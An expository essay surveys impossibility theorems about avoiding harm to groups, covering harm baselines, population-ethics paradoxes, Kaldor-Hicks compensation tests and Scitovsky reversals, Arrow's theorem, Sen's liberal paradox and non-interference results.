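# Impossibility theorems for agents that must avoid harming populations

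## Harm, groups and what an impossibility theorem proves

Many rules of law and ethics forbid an agent, whether a person, a government or a machine, to harm groups of people. Economists, philosophers and, later, computer scientists have asked whether anyone can state such a rule exactly and still get sensible advice from it in every choice. Many of their results are impossibility theorems, which are proofs that no rule meets all of a stated list of conditions. Each condition tends to look reasonable on its own. For example, one condition might be that an outcome better for everyone is better overall, and another that nobody should create miserable people in place of happy ones.

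A choice involving two people is enough to show the difficulty. The philosopher Jacob Ross devised it, and Campbell (2026), in *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm*, gives it these numbers:

| | Anne | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 1 | does not exist |
| Option 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Option 3 | −2,000 | 1,000 |

An option is an action or policy open to the agent. The figures are welfare levels, which measure how good a person's life is for that person. Zero is neutral, and a negative number means the life is bad for the person living it. Anne has 9 less under Option 1 than under Option 2. Bob has 990 less under Option 2 than under Option 3, and Anne has 2,010 less under Option 3 than under Option 2. An agent required to leave nobody worse off than they could have been therefore has no permissible option. Requiring it to minimize the sum of these shortfalls does not help much, because it would then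 have to choose Option 1. That would leave Anne with a life barely worth living and Bob unborn, when Option 2 would give both of them good lives.

All the shortfalls in the table are comparative harms. A person suffers comparative harm under one option if she would be better off under another in which she also exists. She suffers existential harm under an option if she exists with negative welfare under it and would not have existed under another. Nobody suffers either kind of harm by never being born, so Bob has no complaint against Option 1.

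One person can suffer existential and comparative harm at once. Suppose the agent can leave Anne uncreated, create her at welfare level −10 or create her at 10. At −10 she suffers an existential harm of 10 relative to the first option and a comparative harm of 20 relative to the third. Campbell notes that one can let the size of the harm vary with the alternative, or measure it against the option that is best for her, which gives 20. Both approaches require a baseline, meaning an alternative to compare with.

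### Harm to a group

Harm to one person is a shortfall from a baseline. Avoiding harm to a group can mean at least three different things: that no member is worse off than at the baseline, that the group's total or average welfare is no lower, or that its expected welfare (the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) is no lower. For example, suppose four people all have welfare 10 at the baseline, and four policies would change their welfare.

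| | Welfare levels | Total | Average | Who is worse off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 40 | 10 | |
| Reform | 9, 14, 14, 14 | 51 | 12.75 | one person |
| Growth | 10, 10, 10, 10, and a new person at 5 | 45 | 9 | nobody |
| Shrinkage | 12, 12, 12, and the fourth person never born | 36 | 12 | nobody |
| Gamble | all at 12 with probability 0.9, all at 0 otherwise | expected 43.2 | expected 10.8 | everyone, if it fails |

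The rule that no member may be worse off blocks Reform but allows Growth and Shrinkage. A rule about totals allows Reform and Growth but blocks Shrinkage, while a rule about averages allows Reform and Shrinkage but blocks Growth. The expected-welfare rule allows the Gamble, despite a one-in-ten chance that all four people lose everything.

Under risk, the first rule can also be read in two ways. Suppose a lottery will send one of the four to 0 and raise the others to 14. Each person's expected welfare is now 10.5, so everyone's prospects have improved, but someone is certain to end up worse off. Whether the policy harms the group depends on whether the constraint applies to prospects or to results. Most of the theorems about populations deal only with results. *Population Ethics under Risk* points out that their conditions don't cover how to rank options with more than one possible outcome.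 The conditions still constrain an agent that never knows the outcome for certain if its rule for ranking gambles also covers the limiting case of a sure outcome, as such rules normally do.

### The baseline

These theorems depend heavily on their assumptions about which baseline to use, whether welfare can be compared between people, and whether gains compensate for losses, so these assumptions are worth checking in each theorem.

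Whether an impossibility arises can depend on the baseline for measuring harm. In Ross's case, every option was harmful because the comparison was always with whichever option was best for the person concerned. If the baseline is instead fixed as Option 1, perhaps because that is what will happen if the agent does nothing, then Option 1 trivially harms nobody. Option 2 harms nobody either, since Anne gains 9 and Bob gets a good life. In general, if the baseline is fixed and the agent can always choose it, at least one option is harmless. But this approach requires specifying the baseline, and philosophers disagree about what it should be.

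Immerman, in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, considers possible baselines for deciding whether an act harmed someone. One is how the person was doing before the act. This gives the wrong answer when a doctor slows the decline of a patient whose disease is getting worse, because the patient is worse off after the treatment than before it, yet the treatment did not harm him. Most writers instead compare how the person is doing with how he would have been doing had the agent not done the act. This gives the right answer about the doctor but fails in other cases. Suppose Knight, a violent man who has learned restraint in anger management, chokes Phil when he would otherwise have dismembered him. Phil is better off than he would have been, so on this baseline the choking did not harm him, which is hard to believe.

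The baseline could be the agent's doing the moral minimum, meaning that he meets his obligations and does no more. This gives the right verdict in Knight, but it makes harm depend on a prior list of obligations, which is awkward if the rule against harm was supposed to help determine what those obligations are. Immerman's own proposal uses a baseline in which the agent does nothing to the person at all. Johansson and Risberg (2025), in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, reply with the case of a man who kicks Brian very hard while singing him a pleasant song. If the man had done nothing to Brian, he would not have kicked him, and Brian would have been better off, so Immerman's proposal counts the singing as a harm.

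Others doubt the whole approach. According to LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), Adam Wingårdh argues that in most ordinary cases it is neither true nor false that the victim would have been better off without the harmful event. Alastair Norcross holds that there are fundamentally no facts of the form "this act harmed this person", only facts about whether one act is worse for someone than another. *Some Acts Really Harm* (2025) defends the ordinary view against him, partly because tort law needs a definite answer. The theorems mostly avoid this dispute by stipulating a baseline, which is legitimate, but each theorem then applies only to harm as its author measured it.

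### Comparison and compensation

Calling Anne's loss of 9 smaller than Bob's loss of 990 assumes that a unit of welfare means the same for both. Campbell says in a note that the numbers presuppose that welfare can be compared between people on a ratio scale, which has a common unit and a meaningful zero, and calls this a strong but standard assumption. The rule that no member may be worse off needs only each person's ranking of her own possible lives and, for existential harm, a judgement of whether a life is bad. Totals and averages need the common unit. When the number of people can change, totals also need the common zero, because a new person adds her whole welfare level to the sum.

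How much comparison between people we allow affects which rules are possible. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) makes this point about Kenneth Arrow's theorem on combining individual rankings, which allows no such comparisons. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that allowing them is the most promising way to avoid Arrow's result. Such comparisons do not avoid every impossibility theorem, and the population theorems remain a problem even without precise measurement. Arrhenius, in *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions*, proves one that requires only that some lives can be ranked against others.

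Compensation means letting gains, to the same people or to others, make up for a loss. The Reform policy above leaves one person worse off by 1 and three others better off by 4 each. People who let gains to some offset losses to others will favour it, while those who don't will say that no benefit to the other three can answer the loser's complaint. Intermediate views could require that the winners actually pay the loser, or only that they be able to.

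Compensation within a single life is less controversial. If someone pushes you out of the path of a car and you skin your knee, Immerman concludes that you were lucky to be pushed, all things considered. But even within one life, the choice of baseline can let a benefit from one act offset an injury from another without anyone having decided that it should. Johansson and Risberg reverse their example so that a woman kicks Brianna fairly hard while singing her a song so lovely that it outweighs the pain. On the do-nothing baseline, the kick does not harm Brianna, because if the woman had done nothing, Brianna would have missed the song.

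### Doing harm and allowing it

None of this arithmetic depends on how a loss came about. Campbell deliberately writes that an option "results in harm" rather than that it harms. If a bystander could easily save a drowning child and does not, the child suffers a comparative harm, though many would say the bystander only allowed it.

Philosophers have long disputed whether that difference matters morally, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* surveys the debate. James Rachels imagined two men who each want a young cousin dead. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath, while Jones finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels thought the two men equally bad and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Warren Quinn answered that doing harm takes more to justify than allowing it, but that two unjustified acts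 can still be equally wicked.

The distinction between killing and letting die affects whether saving some members of a group can compensate for harming others. Philippa Foot compared a judge who could prevent a riot that would kill five people by framing and executing an innocent man with the driver of a runaway trolley who could steer it away from five people and into one. She thought the driver may kill the one but the judge may not, because the judge could let five die instead of killing anyone, while the driver will kill someone whatever he does. Judith Jarvis Thomson then changed the trolley case so that a bystander controls the switch. Like the judge, the bystander must either kill one person or let five die, but most people still thought it permissible to turn the trolley. Thomson agreed at first but later changed her mind.

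An agent can do harm by failing to act, as when an actor ruins a performance by not turning up, and can allow harm by acting, as when a donor lets a child starve by telephoning to cancel a payment. If a theorem's conditions mention only welfare levels, the proof is the same whether the agent does the harm or allows it. Someone who wants to forbid only doing harm has to add a condition about causation or agency, and then needs a different theorem.

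### How the proofs work

The proofs are often short. One of the shortest, due to the philosopher Larry Temkin, uses a condition that few people would think to question. Under the Pareto principle, an option that is better for everyone is better overall; stronger forms require only that it be better for some and worse for none. Economists normally apply the principle to a fixed set of people. One might extend it to options that contain different people by counting X as better than Y if someone is better off in X than in Y and nobody who exists in both is worse off in X. *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (Sakamoto 2025) sets out the consequences of this extension.

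| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 2 | 1 | does not exist |
| V | 1 | does not exist | 2 |
| W | does not exist | 2 | 1 |

Only Person 1 exists in both U and V, and she is better off in U, so U is better than V. Only Person 3 exists in both V and W, and she is better off in V, so V is better than W. By the same reasoning about Person 2, W is better than U, which makes the ranking cyclic.

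Acyclicity requires that this never happens. The requirement matters in practice because a ranking without circles leaves at least one option in any finite set that no other option beats, whereas in a circle like this one every option loses to another. The circle shows that no ranking satisfies both the extended Pareto principle and acyclicity, which is a small impossibility theorem. Larger ones are proved in the same way, by listing the conditions, building a chain of cases in which each condition forces one step, and reaching a result that another condition rules out.

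Temkin's example concerns a population axiology, a ranking of populations by goodness, including populations that differ in size and membership. Whether an act is permissible is a further question. An option is permissible if choosing it would not be wrong, and required if it is the only permissible one. Act-consequentialism is a common way to connect the ranking to permissibility. On this view, an act is right only if its outcome is at least as good as that of every alternative. Because the ranking in Temkin's example is circular, each of the three acts has a worse outcome than one of the others, so all three are wrong.

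One can reject the bridge, though, and then the contradiction may not follow. Gustaf Arrhenius (2022), in *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity*, borrows an example from Derek Parfit. A woman may permissibly have a child with a mild disability, or have no child. But if she could also have the same child without the disability, having the child with the disability plausibly becomes wrong. Whether an option is permissible depends on what else is available, so permissibility need not behave like "better than".

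Arrhenius nevertheless shows that the contradiction recurs. Most of his conditions imply that if choosing one outcome in a given situation would be wrong, then so would choosing another. Applied one after another, these conditions make every option wrong, which contradicts his further condition that an agent must be able to avoid acting wrongly in any situation.

### What follows from a contradiction

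The proof shows that at least one condition must be rejected, but not which one. Moberger (2024), in *Impossible Ethics*, compares this to a lottery with a trillion tickets and one winner. It is reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose. These beliefs cannot all be true, but that gives nobody a reason to pick out any particular ticket as the winner.

Sometimes there is a further reason to reject a particular condition. The extended Pareto principle is implausible even apart from cycles, because it ranks a world with one very happy person above a world with a million people almost as happy, provided that she is one of the million and would be slightly less happy there. Many will reject the principle for that reason alone and keep acyclicity. Temkin instead concluded that moral rankings can be cyclic. A reader may also reject an assumption that is not among the listed conditions,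 such as one about how to measure welfare. Researchers therefore keep weakening their conditions, since weaker conditions are harder to reject.

*A New Argument for Moral Error Theory* starts from the inconsistency of several plausible conditions in population ethics and argues that no moral judgement is true. Moberger denies that the theorems support any such conclusion. The lottery example gives a reason for caution, since it shows that a set of beliefs can be inconsistent even when nearly all of them are correct.

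The theorems also come from separate fields, and no single theorem covers them all. Sakamoto cites several from economics. Peter Diamond proved in 1965 that treating all generations alike conflicts with a strong form of the Pareto principle when the future is endless. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that a minimal respect for personal liberty conflicts with the Pareto principle, and Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell proved in 2001 that any continuous rule giving weight to something other than welfare must violate it. Sen's proof doesn't use numerical measures of welfare, Diamond's requires infinitely many generations, and the population theorems apply only when the number or identity of people can vary. Escaping one theorem therefore doesn't guarantee escaping the others.

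## Compensation tests since 1939

The Pareto principle does not determine whether a change is an improvement if the change makes some people better off and others worse off, as almost every economic reform does. Hicks (1939) explained in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics* that this happens because reforms change prices, and any price change helps people on one side of a market and hurts those on the other.

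Economists had often weighed some people's gains from a policy against other people's losses, but in 1932 Lionel Robbins argued that comparing different people's satisfactions has no scientific basis. Roy Harrod replied that on this view economists could not even recommend repealing the Corn Laws, the British tariffs on grain, whose repeal in 1846 helped people who bought bread and hurt landowners. If economists took Robbins strictly, Harrod wrote, the economist as adviser would be "completely stultified" (quoted in HET Website's *The Paretian System*).

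Nicholas Kaldor proposed a compensation test in 1939, and John Hicks adopted it the same year. The test allowed an economist to recommend a change that harmed some people if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. Kaldor thought that whether the winners should actually pay was a political question.

### The two tests

Let X be the present situation and Y the proposed one. Redistribution means sharing out differently the goods that a situation makes available.

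- **Kaldor test:** Y passes against X if some redistribution from Y would leave nobody worse off than in X and somebody better off.
- **Hicks test:** Y passes against X if no redistribution from X would leave nobody worse off than in Y and somebody better off.

A change passes the Kaldor test if the winners could compensate the losers afterward. It passes the Hicks test if the losers could not bribe the winners to forgo it. Hicks's 1939 article uses Kaldor's condition, but economists now attach his name to the second test. Lozada (2021), using definitions by Takashi Hayashi, shows that Y passes the Hicks test against X exactly when X fails the Kaldor test against Y.

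Neither test adds one person's welfare to another's, so neither needs a common unit of welfare. The Reform policy from the previous section lowered one person from 10 to 9 and raised three others to 14. It passes the Kaldor test if the three could bring the first person back to 10 and remain above 10 themselves, even if they give her nothing.

### Reversals and cycles

In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky found that a change and its reversal can both pass the Kaldor test. The following welfare figures for two people are an example.

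| | Actual welfare | Reachable by redistribution |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 2 | 3, 5 |
| B | 2, 4 | 6, 3 |

Moving from A to B passes the test, because redistribution from B could reach (6, 3), which is better for both people than A's (5, 2). Once B is in place, moving back to A also passes, because redistribution from A could reach (3, 5), which is better for both than B's (2, 4). An agent following the test would have grounds to switch back and forth forever.

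Feldman's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* explains how the test can approve both a change and its reversal in Scitovsky's two-person, two-good example. The change increases the total of one good and reduces the total of the other. Whether the old or new totals can do more for people depends on how the goods are divided, and the test starts from different divisions for the change and for its reversal.

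Scitovsky's remedy was a double test, which requires a change to pass both the Kaldor test and the Hicks test. In the table, moving from A to B fails the Hicks test because A could reach (3, 5), and moving back fails it because B could reach (6, 3). The double test therefore leaves A and B unranked. It can never favour both a change and its reversal.

It can still go wrong with three options. Gorman (1955), in *The Intransitivity of Certain Criteria Used in Welfare Economics*, proved that the double test is not transitive: one option can beat a second, and the second a third, without the first beating the third. In the case that HET Website uses to illustrate this, the first and third options are merely unranked, so the first remains unbeaten. But full circles are possible too. Suppose each of three options permits only one redistribution:

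| | Actual welfare | Reachable by redistribution |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 7 | 6, 4 |
| Q | 3, 5 | 2, 8 |
| R | 5, 3 | 4, 6 |

Q beats P because Q could reach (2, 8), which is better for both people than P's (1, 7), while nothing reachable from P is at least as good for both as Q's (3, 5). In the same way, R beats Q because R could reach (4, 6), and P beats R because P could reach (6, 4). No acyclic ranking can agree with the double test in all three comparisons.

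The result of the double test also depends on how goods happen to be divided. Suppose that the goods in B could also yield welfare of (7, 1), and that no redistribution from A would give the first person as much as 7. If society divides B's goods that way, B passes the double test against A, although B offers the same possibilities as before. Paul Samuelson concluded in 1950 that one should compare all the distributions that each situation makes possible. On his criterion, Y is better than X only if Y's utility frontier, the boundary of the welfare levels that redistribution can reach, lies entirely outside X's. This prevents reversals and cycles, but it leaves two situations unranked whenever their frontiers cross, as those of A and B do. The criterion is therefore much less useful to economists who want to recommend reforms.

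Economists disagree about how much this matters in practice. Schmitz and Zerbe argue in *Scitovsky Reversals and Efficiency Criteria in Policy Analysis* that reversals occur only in severely limited circumstances. But cost-benefit analysts usually apply the tests by adding up people's compensating variations, which creates a further problem. A winner's compensating variation is the most she could pay after a change and still be as well off as before it. A loser's is the least she would accept as compensation, counted as a negative amount. Robin Boadway showed in 1974 that the total can be positive both for a change and for its reversal, even when the total quantities of goods stay the same and neither move passes the Kaldor test. Feldman notes that the money measure is consistent if there is only one good or if relative prices do not change. Building one bridge may come close enough to meeting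 the second condition, but reforming a country's whole trade policy probably will not.

### Compensation that nobody pays

Amartya Sen raised a moral question that applies even to a consistent test: why is a change an improvement just because the winners could compensate the losers? If the winners do pay in full, the change is a Pareto improvement and the test is unnecessary. Otherwise, the possibility of payment does not make the losers any better off.

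In Lozada's example, a theft passes the Kaldor test if the thief is rich enough that he could have paid the owner's asking price and still gained, but fails if he is too poor to pay it. Lozada also proves that a change which increases the supply of some good, and reduces the supply of none, passes the test even if it makes everyone worse off. It passes because the extra goods could have been shared out to everyone's benefit, whether or not they were. A rule against harming groups could therefore hardly use such a test on its own.

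Hicks wrote that "economic progress has accumulated a roll of victims", because reformers had usually not compensated the people they hurt. He did not think they always should, since some of those people had taken a risk they could have foreseen. But he advised economists to consider every reform together with some compensation, and to count any production lost by paying it. Schmitz and Zerbe point out that compensation is often expensive to arrange, and that attempting it could turn a very good project into a very bad one.

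Some harms may be beyond compensation. In *Harming Irreparably*, DeMartino argues that the Kaldor-Hicks approach assumes that, for any loss, some finite amount of money or other goods would leave the person as well off as before. He asks whether one father in a million would be indifferent between having his child and having a sum of money. Losing one's honour or a fundamental right may be similar. An apology or public recognition can sometimes repair part of such a harm, and a payment may help by showing that the apology is sincere, but the payment does not restore what the victim lost. Some evidence suggests that people do not treat all payments as compensation. Offers of money to communities near an unwanted project have sometimes reduced support for it, while communities have sometimes accepted public amenities instead.

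Taken literally, though, this objection makes the Kaldor test stricter. If nothing the winners could transfer would make up for the loss of a child, then a policy that causes even one such loss fails the test. DeMartino is really criticizing economists who assume that a large enough sum always exists. Without that assumption, the test blocks any reform that is sure to do irreparable harm to someone, and so loses much of its advantage over the Pareto principle.

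### Do losses even out?

Defenders of the tests argue that even if losers are never compensated, a society that regularly adopts policies passing the test will make everyone better off in the long run, because people who lose from one policy will gain from others. Hicks suggested this in 1941, and A. Mitchell Polinsky and Deirdre McCloskey have since defended versions of it. DeMartino considers it the best defence available because, if it is right, there will be no losers to compensate in the end.

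Suppose each policy gives half the population a gain of 3 and the other half a loss of 2, with the winners chosen at random afresh each time. Over a hundred policies, a person can expect to gain 50 in total, and her chance of ending up worse off is about 1.8 percent. Over ten policies, that chance is 17 percent. The promise therefore requires people to live through many policies, and even then it holds only approximately. In a country of ten million, about 180,000 people would still lose overall after a hundred policies.

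The result also depends on each person's luck being independent from one policy to the next. If the same half of the population loses every time, each person in that half ends up 200 worse off, even though each policy's gains and losses are unchanged. With these numbers, anyone who wins less than 40 percent of the time should expect to lose overall. No single loss can be too large either. A loss of 60 would cancel the expected gain, and a person who dies or is ruined early cannot collect later benefits. Polinsky made this condition explicit by assuming that no loss, and no accumulation of losses, would bankrupt anyone.

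A series of policies that each pass the Kaldor test can also leave everyone worse off. In Scitovsky's case, suppose society moves from A, where welfare is (5, 2), to B and then to C, which has the same goods as A but divides them so wastefully that welfare is (4, 1). Both moves pass the test. The second passes because redistribution from C could reach (3, 5), which is better for both people than B. Lozada cites a 2020 article by Bruce Chapman in which three such moves likewise leave everyone worse off.

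McCloskey argues from history, asking whether people would rather be born into a society that had forbidden every harmful innovation and stayed at $3 a day, or into one that had allowed them and reached $137. This is a good argument against giving every loser a veto. It is a weaker argument against compensating them, since the richer society could also have a generous safety net, as McCloskey acknowledges. The people who gained most were also often not the people who lost. A ruined weaver's descendants may be rich, but their wealth does not compensate the weaver.

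DeMartino argues that losses have fallen repeatedly on the same people. In the United States, investors and high earners gained from financial liberalisation, tax changes and successive rounds of trade liberalisation, while displaced workers generally failed to find equally well-paid jobs. He calls this prima facie evidence, which seems right, because inequality can rise even when everyone gains, and showing that the same people kept losing would require following individuals across many policies. The evidence still puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that the losses even out.

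### Floors

If some losses cannot be compensated, a rule could forbid those and allow trade-offs among the rest. Robert Nozick treated rights this way, as constraints that no amount of public benefit can override. Sen and Martha Nussbaum similarly deny, in their capabilities approach, that good pay makes up for a lack of political freedom.

Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, applies the idea to an economy in which AI can do much of the valuable cognitive work. Ruan worries that a system pursuing a single total on a large scale would hide who loses and how badly. The proposal sets four kinds of floor:

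- basic flourishing, which includes health and material security;
- agency, which includes meaningful consent and freedom from manipulation;
- distribution, so that small benefits to many people cannot outweigh severe harm to a few;
- the planet's physical limits.

Ruan lets institutions trade one good for another above the floors but restricts compensation below them. More entertainment, for instance, could not automatically make up for coercion or the loss of basic health. An AI deployment counts as beneficial only if it does more good than a credible alternative, breaches no floor, and does not hide severe or irreversible harm to any group behind a favourable total.

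Floors can conflict. Suppose that in an epidemic only compulsory treatment would keep everyone above the health floor, but compulsion breaches the agency floor. Hard floors then forbid both imposing the treatment and not imposing it, so the agent has no permissible option. Ruan mentions several ways to implement floors, including hard limits, vetoes, strict priority and steep penalties, but does not rank them. Strict priority for health over agency would resolve the epidemic case, but it would also justify any amount of coercion for the smallest reduction in a health shortfall. A steep penalty avoids that, but it allows compensation again, though only when the gain is large enough to outweigh the breach.

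Keeping one person above a welfare floor can also conflict with raising others above it. Suppose the floor is at welfare level 5, and a policy would raise a thousand people from 2 to 8 while lowering one person from 5.1 to 4.9. A rule against pushing anyone below the floor blocks the policy and leaves the thousand below it. A rule that minimises the number of people below the floor allows the policy, but only by letting the thousand people's gains outweigh the one person's loss. Population ethicists ask a similar question about whether happy lives can make up for miserable ones. Ruan leaves the weights and floors to constitutional, democratic, professional and community judgement, but where people disagree about them, those institutions need a rule for combining conflicting views.

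## Liberty, unanimity and non-interference in social choice

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could combine people's conflicting rankings of the options into one ranking for society. He proved that with three or more options no rule meets all of the following conditions:

- Whatever rankings people have, the rule produces a social ranking that covers every pair of options and is transitive.
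- If everyone prefers one option to another, society prefers it too.
- Society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- Nobody is a dictator, meaning someone whose preferences society follows whatever everyone else wants.

Majority voting fails the first condition. If three voters rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Awarding points for places in each ranking avoids this cycle but violates the third condition, because the group's order of two options can change when voters only change where they rank a third.

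Arrow's rule uses only rankings, so it cannot take into account that a change harms one person slightly and benefits another greatly. Amartya Sen later showed that measuring each person's welfare precisely does not help unless one can also compare the measurements between people. In the first section's example, one person loses 1 under the Reform policy. Without a common unit, one may multiply all her welfare numbers by 100 without changing their meaning, which makes her loss 100. A rule that must give the same answer in both cases cannot weigh her loss against the others' gains.

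*Welfarist Control Design* sets out which rules become available under different assumptions about comparison. They disagree about Reform:

| What one can compare | Rule | Reform (9, 14, 14, 14) or baseline (10, 10, 10, 10)? |
|---|---|---|
| Who is worse off than whom | Rank options by the worst-off person's welfare | Baseline, 10 to 9 |
| Sizes of gains and losses | Add up welfare, with or without weights | Reform, 51 to 40 with equal weights |
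| Both | Take the average and adjust it for inequality | Depends on the adjustment |
| Neither, but a fixed benchmark exists | Multiply people's gains over the benchmark | Reform, 24,696 to 10,000 if the benchmark is zero for all |

The first rule needs extra conditions, including one that favours equality. Without the equality condition, a rule could also rank options by the welfare of the median or best-off person. The last rule relaxes Arrow's third condition, because its ranking of two options also depends on the benchmark.

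### Sen's liberal paradox

Comparing people's welfare does not help avoid another impossibility theorem, which Sen (1970) proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*. He began with matters that seem to be a person's own business, such as the colour of her walls or whether she sleeps on her back or her belly. Society should leave these to her even if a majority would like her to choose differently. His formal condition requires only that at least two people each have the final say over how society ranks one pair of options. He proved that no rule can satisfy this condition, the Pareto principle and acyclicity for every pattern of preferences.

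His example has one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel then notorious for its sex scenes, and two people called Prude and Lewd. Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) gives their rankings:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | nobody reads it |

Prude wants nobody to read the book, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd wants to read it, but he would enjoy Prude's discomfort even more. Whether Lewd reads the book or nobody does is Lewd's business, so society must prefer that Lewd reads it. Whether Prude reads it or nobody does is Prude's business, so society must prefer that nobody does. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so by the Pareto principle society must too. Society then prefers Prude reading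 to Lewd reading, Lewd reading to nobody reading, and nobody reading to Prude reading.

To prove the theorem in general, suppose Ann has the final say between x and y, and Ben between z and w. If these are the same two options, the rule fails when Ann and Ben disagree about them. If the pairs share one option, the preferences in the book example produce a circle. If all four options are different, let Ann rank them w, x, y, z and Ben y, z, w, x, and let everyone else agree with them wherever they agree with each other. Then society must prefer x to y because Ann does, y to z because everyone does, z to w because Ben does, and w to x because everyone does, which is again a circle. The proof uses neither transitivity nor Arrow's third condition, so giving those up does not avoid Sen's theorem. Researchers now apply both Sen's and Arrow's theorems to AI trained on human feedback.

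One reply is that a rule could ignore preferences like those of Prude and Lewd, who each care more about what the other reads than about what they read themselves. But this makes liberty depend on people not being nosy. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* shows that a similar conflict arises for Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom, on which a person is free only if nobody has arbitrary power over her. A republican cannot easily avoid this conflict by restricting preferences, since freedom in this sense is supposed to hold whatever other people want.

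Another reply, proposed by Allan Gibbard in 1974, is to let people waive their rights. If Prude refuses to read the book, Lewd will read it, which Prude likes even less. So Prude has reason to read it himself, and both men prefer that to Lewd's reading it. This keeps the Pareto principle, but Prude ends up reading a book he dislikes to stop someone else enjoying it. If he had promised to read it, someone might also have to check that he did. Many liberals would rather not apply the Pareto principle to preferences of this kind.

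### Non-interference

Marco Mariotti and Roberto Veneziani base their approach to liberty on John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which holds that the only good reason for exercising power over someone against his will is to prevent harm to others. They infer that society has no reason to turn against a person because of a change that leaves everyone else as they were. In *No-harm principle, rationality, and Pareto optimality in games*, Hargreaves Heap and Ismail (2022) summarize the resulting principle of non-interference as requiring that society's preferences not change when only one individual's circumstances change and everyone else is indifferent.

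More exactly, suppose society prefers A to B. One person's welfare then falls under both options, or rises under both, while everyone else's stays the same. If she is still better off under A than under B, society must not switch to preferring B.

Ranking outcomes by total welfare violates this principle. Suppose outcome A gives two people welfare levels of 10 and 2, and outcome B gives them 3 and 8. A has the larger total, 12 against 11. Then bad luck leaves the first person with 5 under A and 2 under B. The totals are now 7 and 10, so the rule now ranks B higher, although she is the only one affected and A is still better for her.

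Ranking options by the worst-off person respects the principle when someone's welfare falls, but can violate it when someone's welfare rises. Suppose option A gives two people welfare of 5 and 4, and option B gives them 3 and 8. The rule favours A, because the worst-off person has 4 under A and 3 under B. If the first person's welfare rises to 10 under A and 7 under B, the rule favours B, because the worst-off person now has 4 under A and 7 under B. In 2009 Mariotti and Veneziani showed that the principle limited to losses, together with a strong Pareto principle and equal treatment of people, leads to a refined version of this rule, which breaks ties by looking at the next worst-off person.

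In 2013 they proved that the full principle leads to dictatorship if society must also follow unanimous preferences. A two-person example shows why. Suppose society sides with the first person by preferring A, which gives the two people welfare of 10 and 2, to B, which gives them 3 and 8. Lower the first person's welfare to 3 under A and 2 under B. She is still better off under A, so the principle forbids society to switch to B. Now raise the second person's welfare from 2 to 5 under A and from 8 to 100 under B. If society switched to B at this point, undoing the last change would lower his welfare under both options but still leave him better off under B, so the principle would forbid society to go back to A. But society did prefer A before that change, so it cannot have switched. It must still prefer A, even though the first person gains only 1 from A and the second loses 95.

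Similar steps lead from any conflict between the two people to any other, so whoever wins one conflict wins them all. Society can't rank the two options in a conflict as tied either. If it did, making one option slightly better for both people would make society side with one person, and making it slightly worse would make society side with the other. Each person would then have to win every conflict, which is impossible.

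This argument already permits comparisons of welfare between people, so allowing them, which avoids the impossibility in Arrow's theorem, doesn't help here. The 2013 version assumes that only welfare counts, since it treats options with the same welfare levels alike. In *The Liberal Ethics of Non-Interference* (2020), Mariotti and Veneziani drop that assumption. A rule may then also depend on other things, such as rights or how an outcome came about, but any rule that satisfies unanimity and non-interference is still dictatorial.

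The argument is weakest in its step from Mill to the full principle. Mill objected to interference with conduct that affects only the person concerned. In the examples, the first person's change of luck affects only her, but the choice between A and B affects both people. When she becomes much better off, one may reasonably think that the other person's claim now matters more. Giving him priority for that reason does not punish her, so a liberal can probably reject the full principle without much regret.

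### Giving weight to something besides welfare

A rule that treats doing harm as worse than allowing it weighs how a loss came about as well as its size. Kaplow and Shavell (2001), in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*, proved that a rule of this general kind will sometimes prefer an option that is worse for everyone.

They call a rule non-welfarist if it does not depend solely on people's welfare. Such a rule must rank some two situations, X and Y, differently even though each person is equally well off in both. Suppose it gives X the higher score. The proof also assumes that there is some good everyone wants more of, and that the score is continuous in that good, meaning that it never jumps when the amount changes very slightly. If everyone in Y then gets a little more of the good, they are all better off than in X. But if the increase is small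 enough, Y's score stays below X's, so the rule still ranks X higher.

For example, suppose a rule adds up welfare and subtracts 3 if the agent does harm instead of allowing it. If two people would have 10 each either way, doing the harm scores 17 and allowing it scores 20. If doing the harm would instead give them 11 each, it scores 19, which is still lower, so the rule leaves both people with 10. The rule could cancel the penalty on the grounds that people who would be better off would consent, and that consent removes the objection. But it would then no longer give each situation a single score, because the penalty would depend on the alternative.

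Continuity also matters, because without it a rule could rank options by total welfare and consider who did what only to break ties. Such a rule would never prefer an option that was worse for everyone. But the smallest gain in total welfare would then outweigh any amount of harm done, which is not what most people who care about the distinction have in mind.

Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003), in a comment of the same title, accept the proof but think Kaplow and Shavell draw too broad a conclusion from it. Social choice theorists normally call a rule welfarist only if it also ranks welfare levels the same way in every society, and the theorem does not show that a rule must do this without further assumptions. For example, two countries could have the same welfare levels, but in one of them half the population had enslaved the ancestors of the other half. A rule could count the descendants'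 welfare double in that country and treat everyone equally in the other. Within each country, the rule would depend only on welfare and never favour an option that is worse for everyone, but its weights would depend on the country's history.

In their reply, Kaplow and Shavell (2004) agree but say this is irrelevant to their purpose. The principles they had in mind, such as that the punishment should fit the crime, distinguish between options within a single society. If two legal systems give everyone the same welfare but punishments fit the crime in only one of them, someone who holds that principle is not indifferent between the two. They add that the further assumptions, including transitivity and independence, seem compelling to them anyway.

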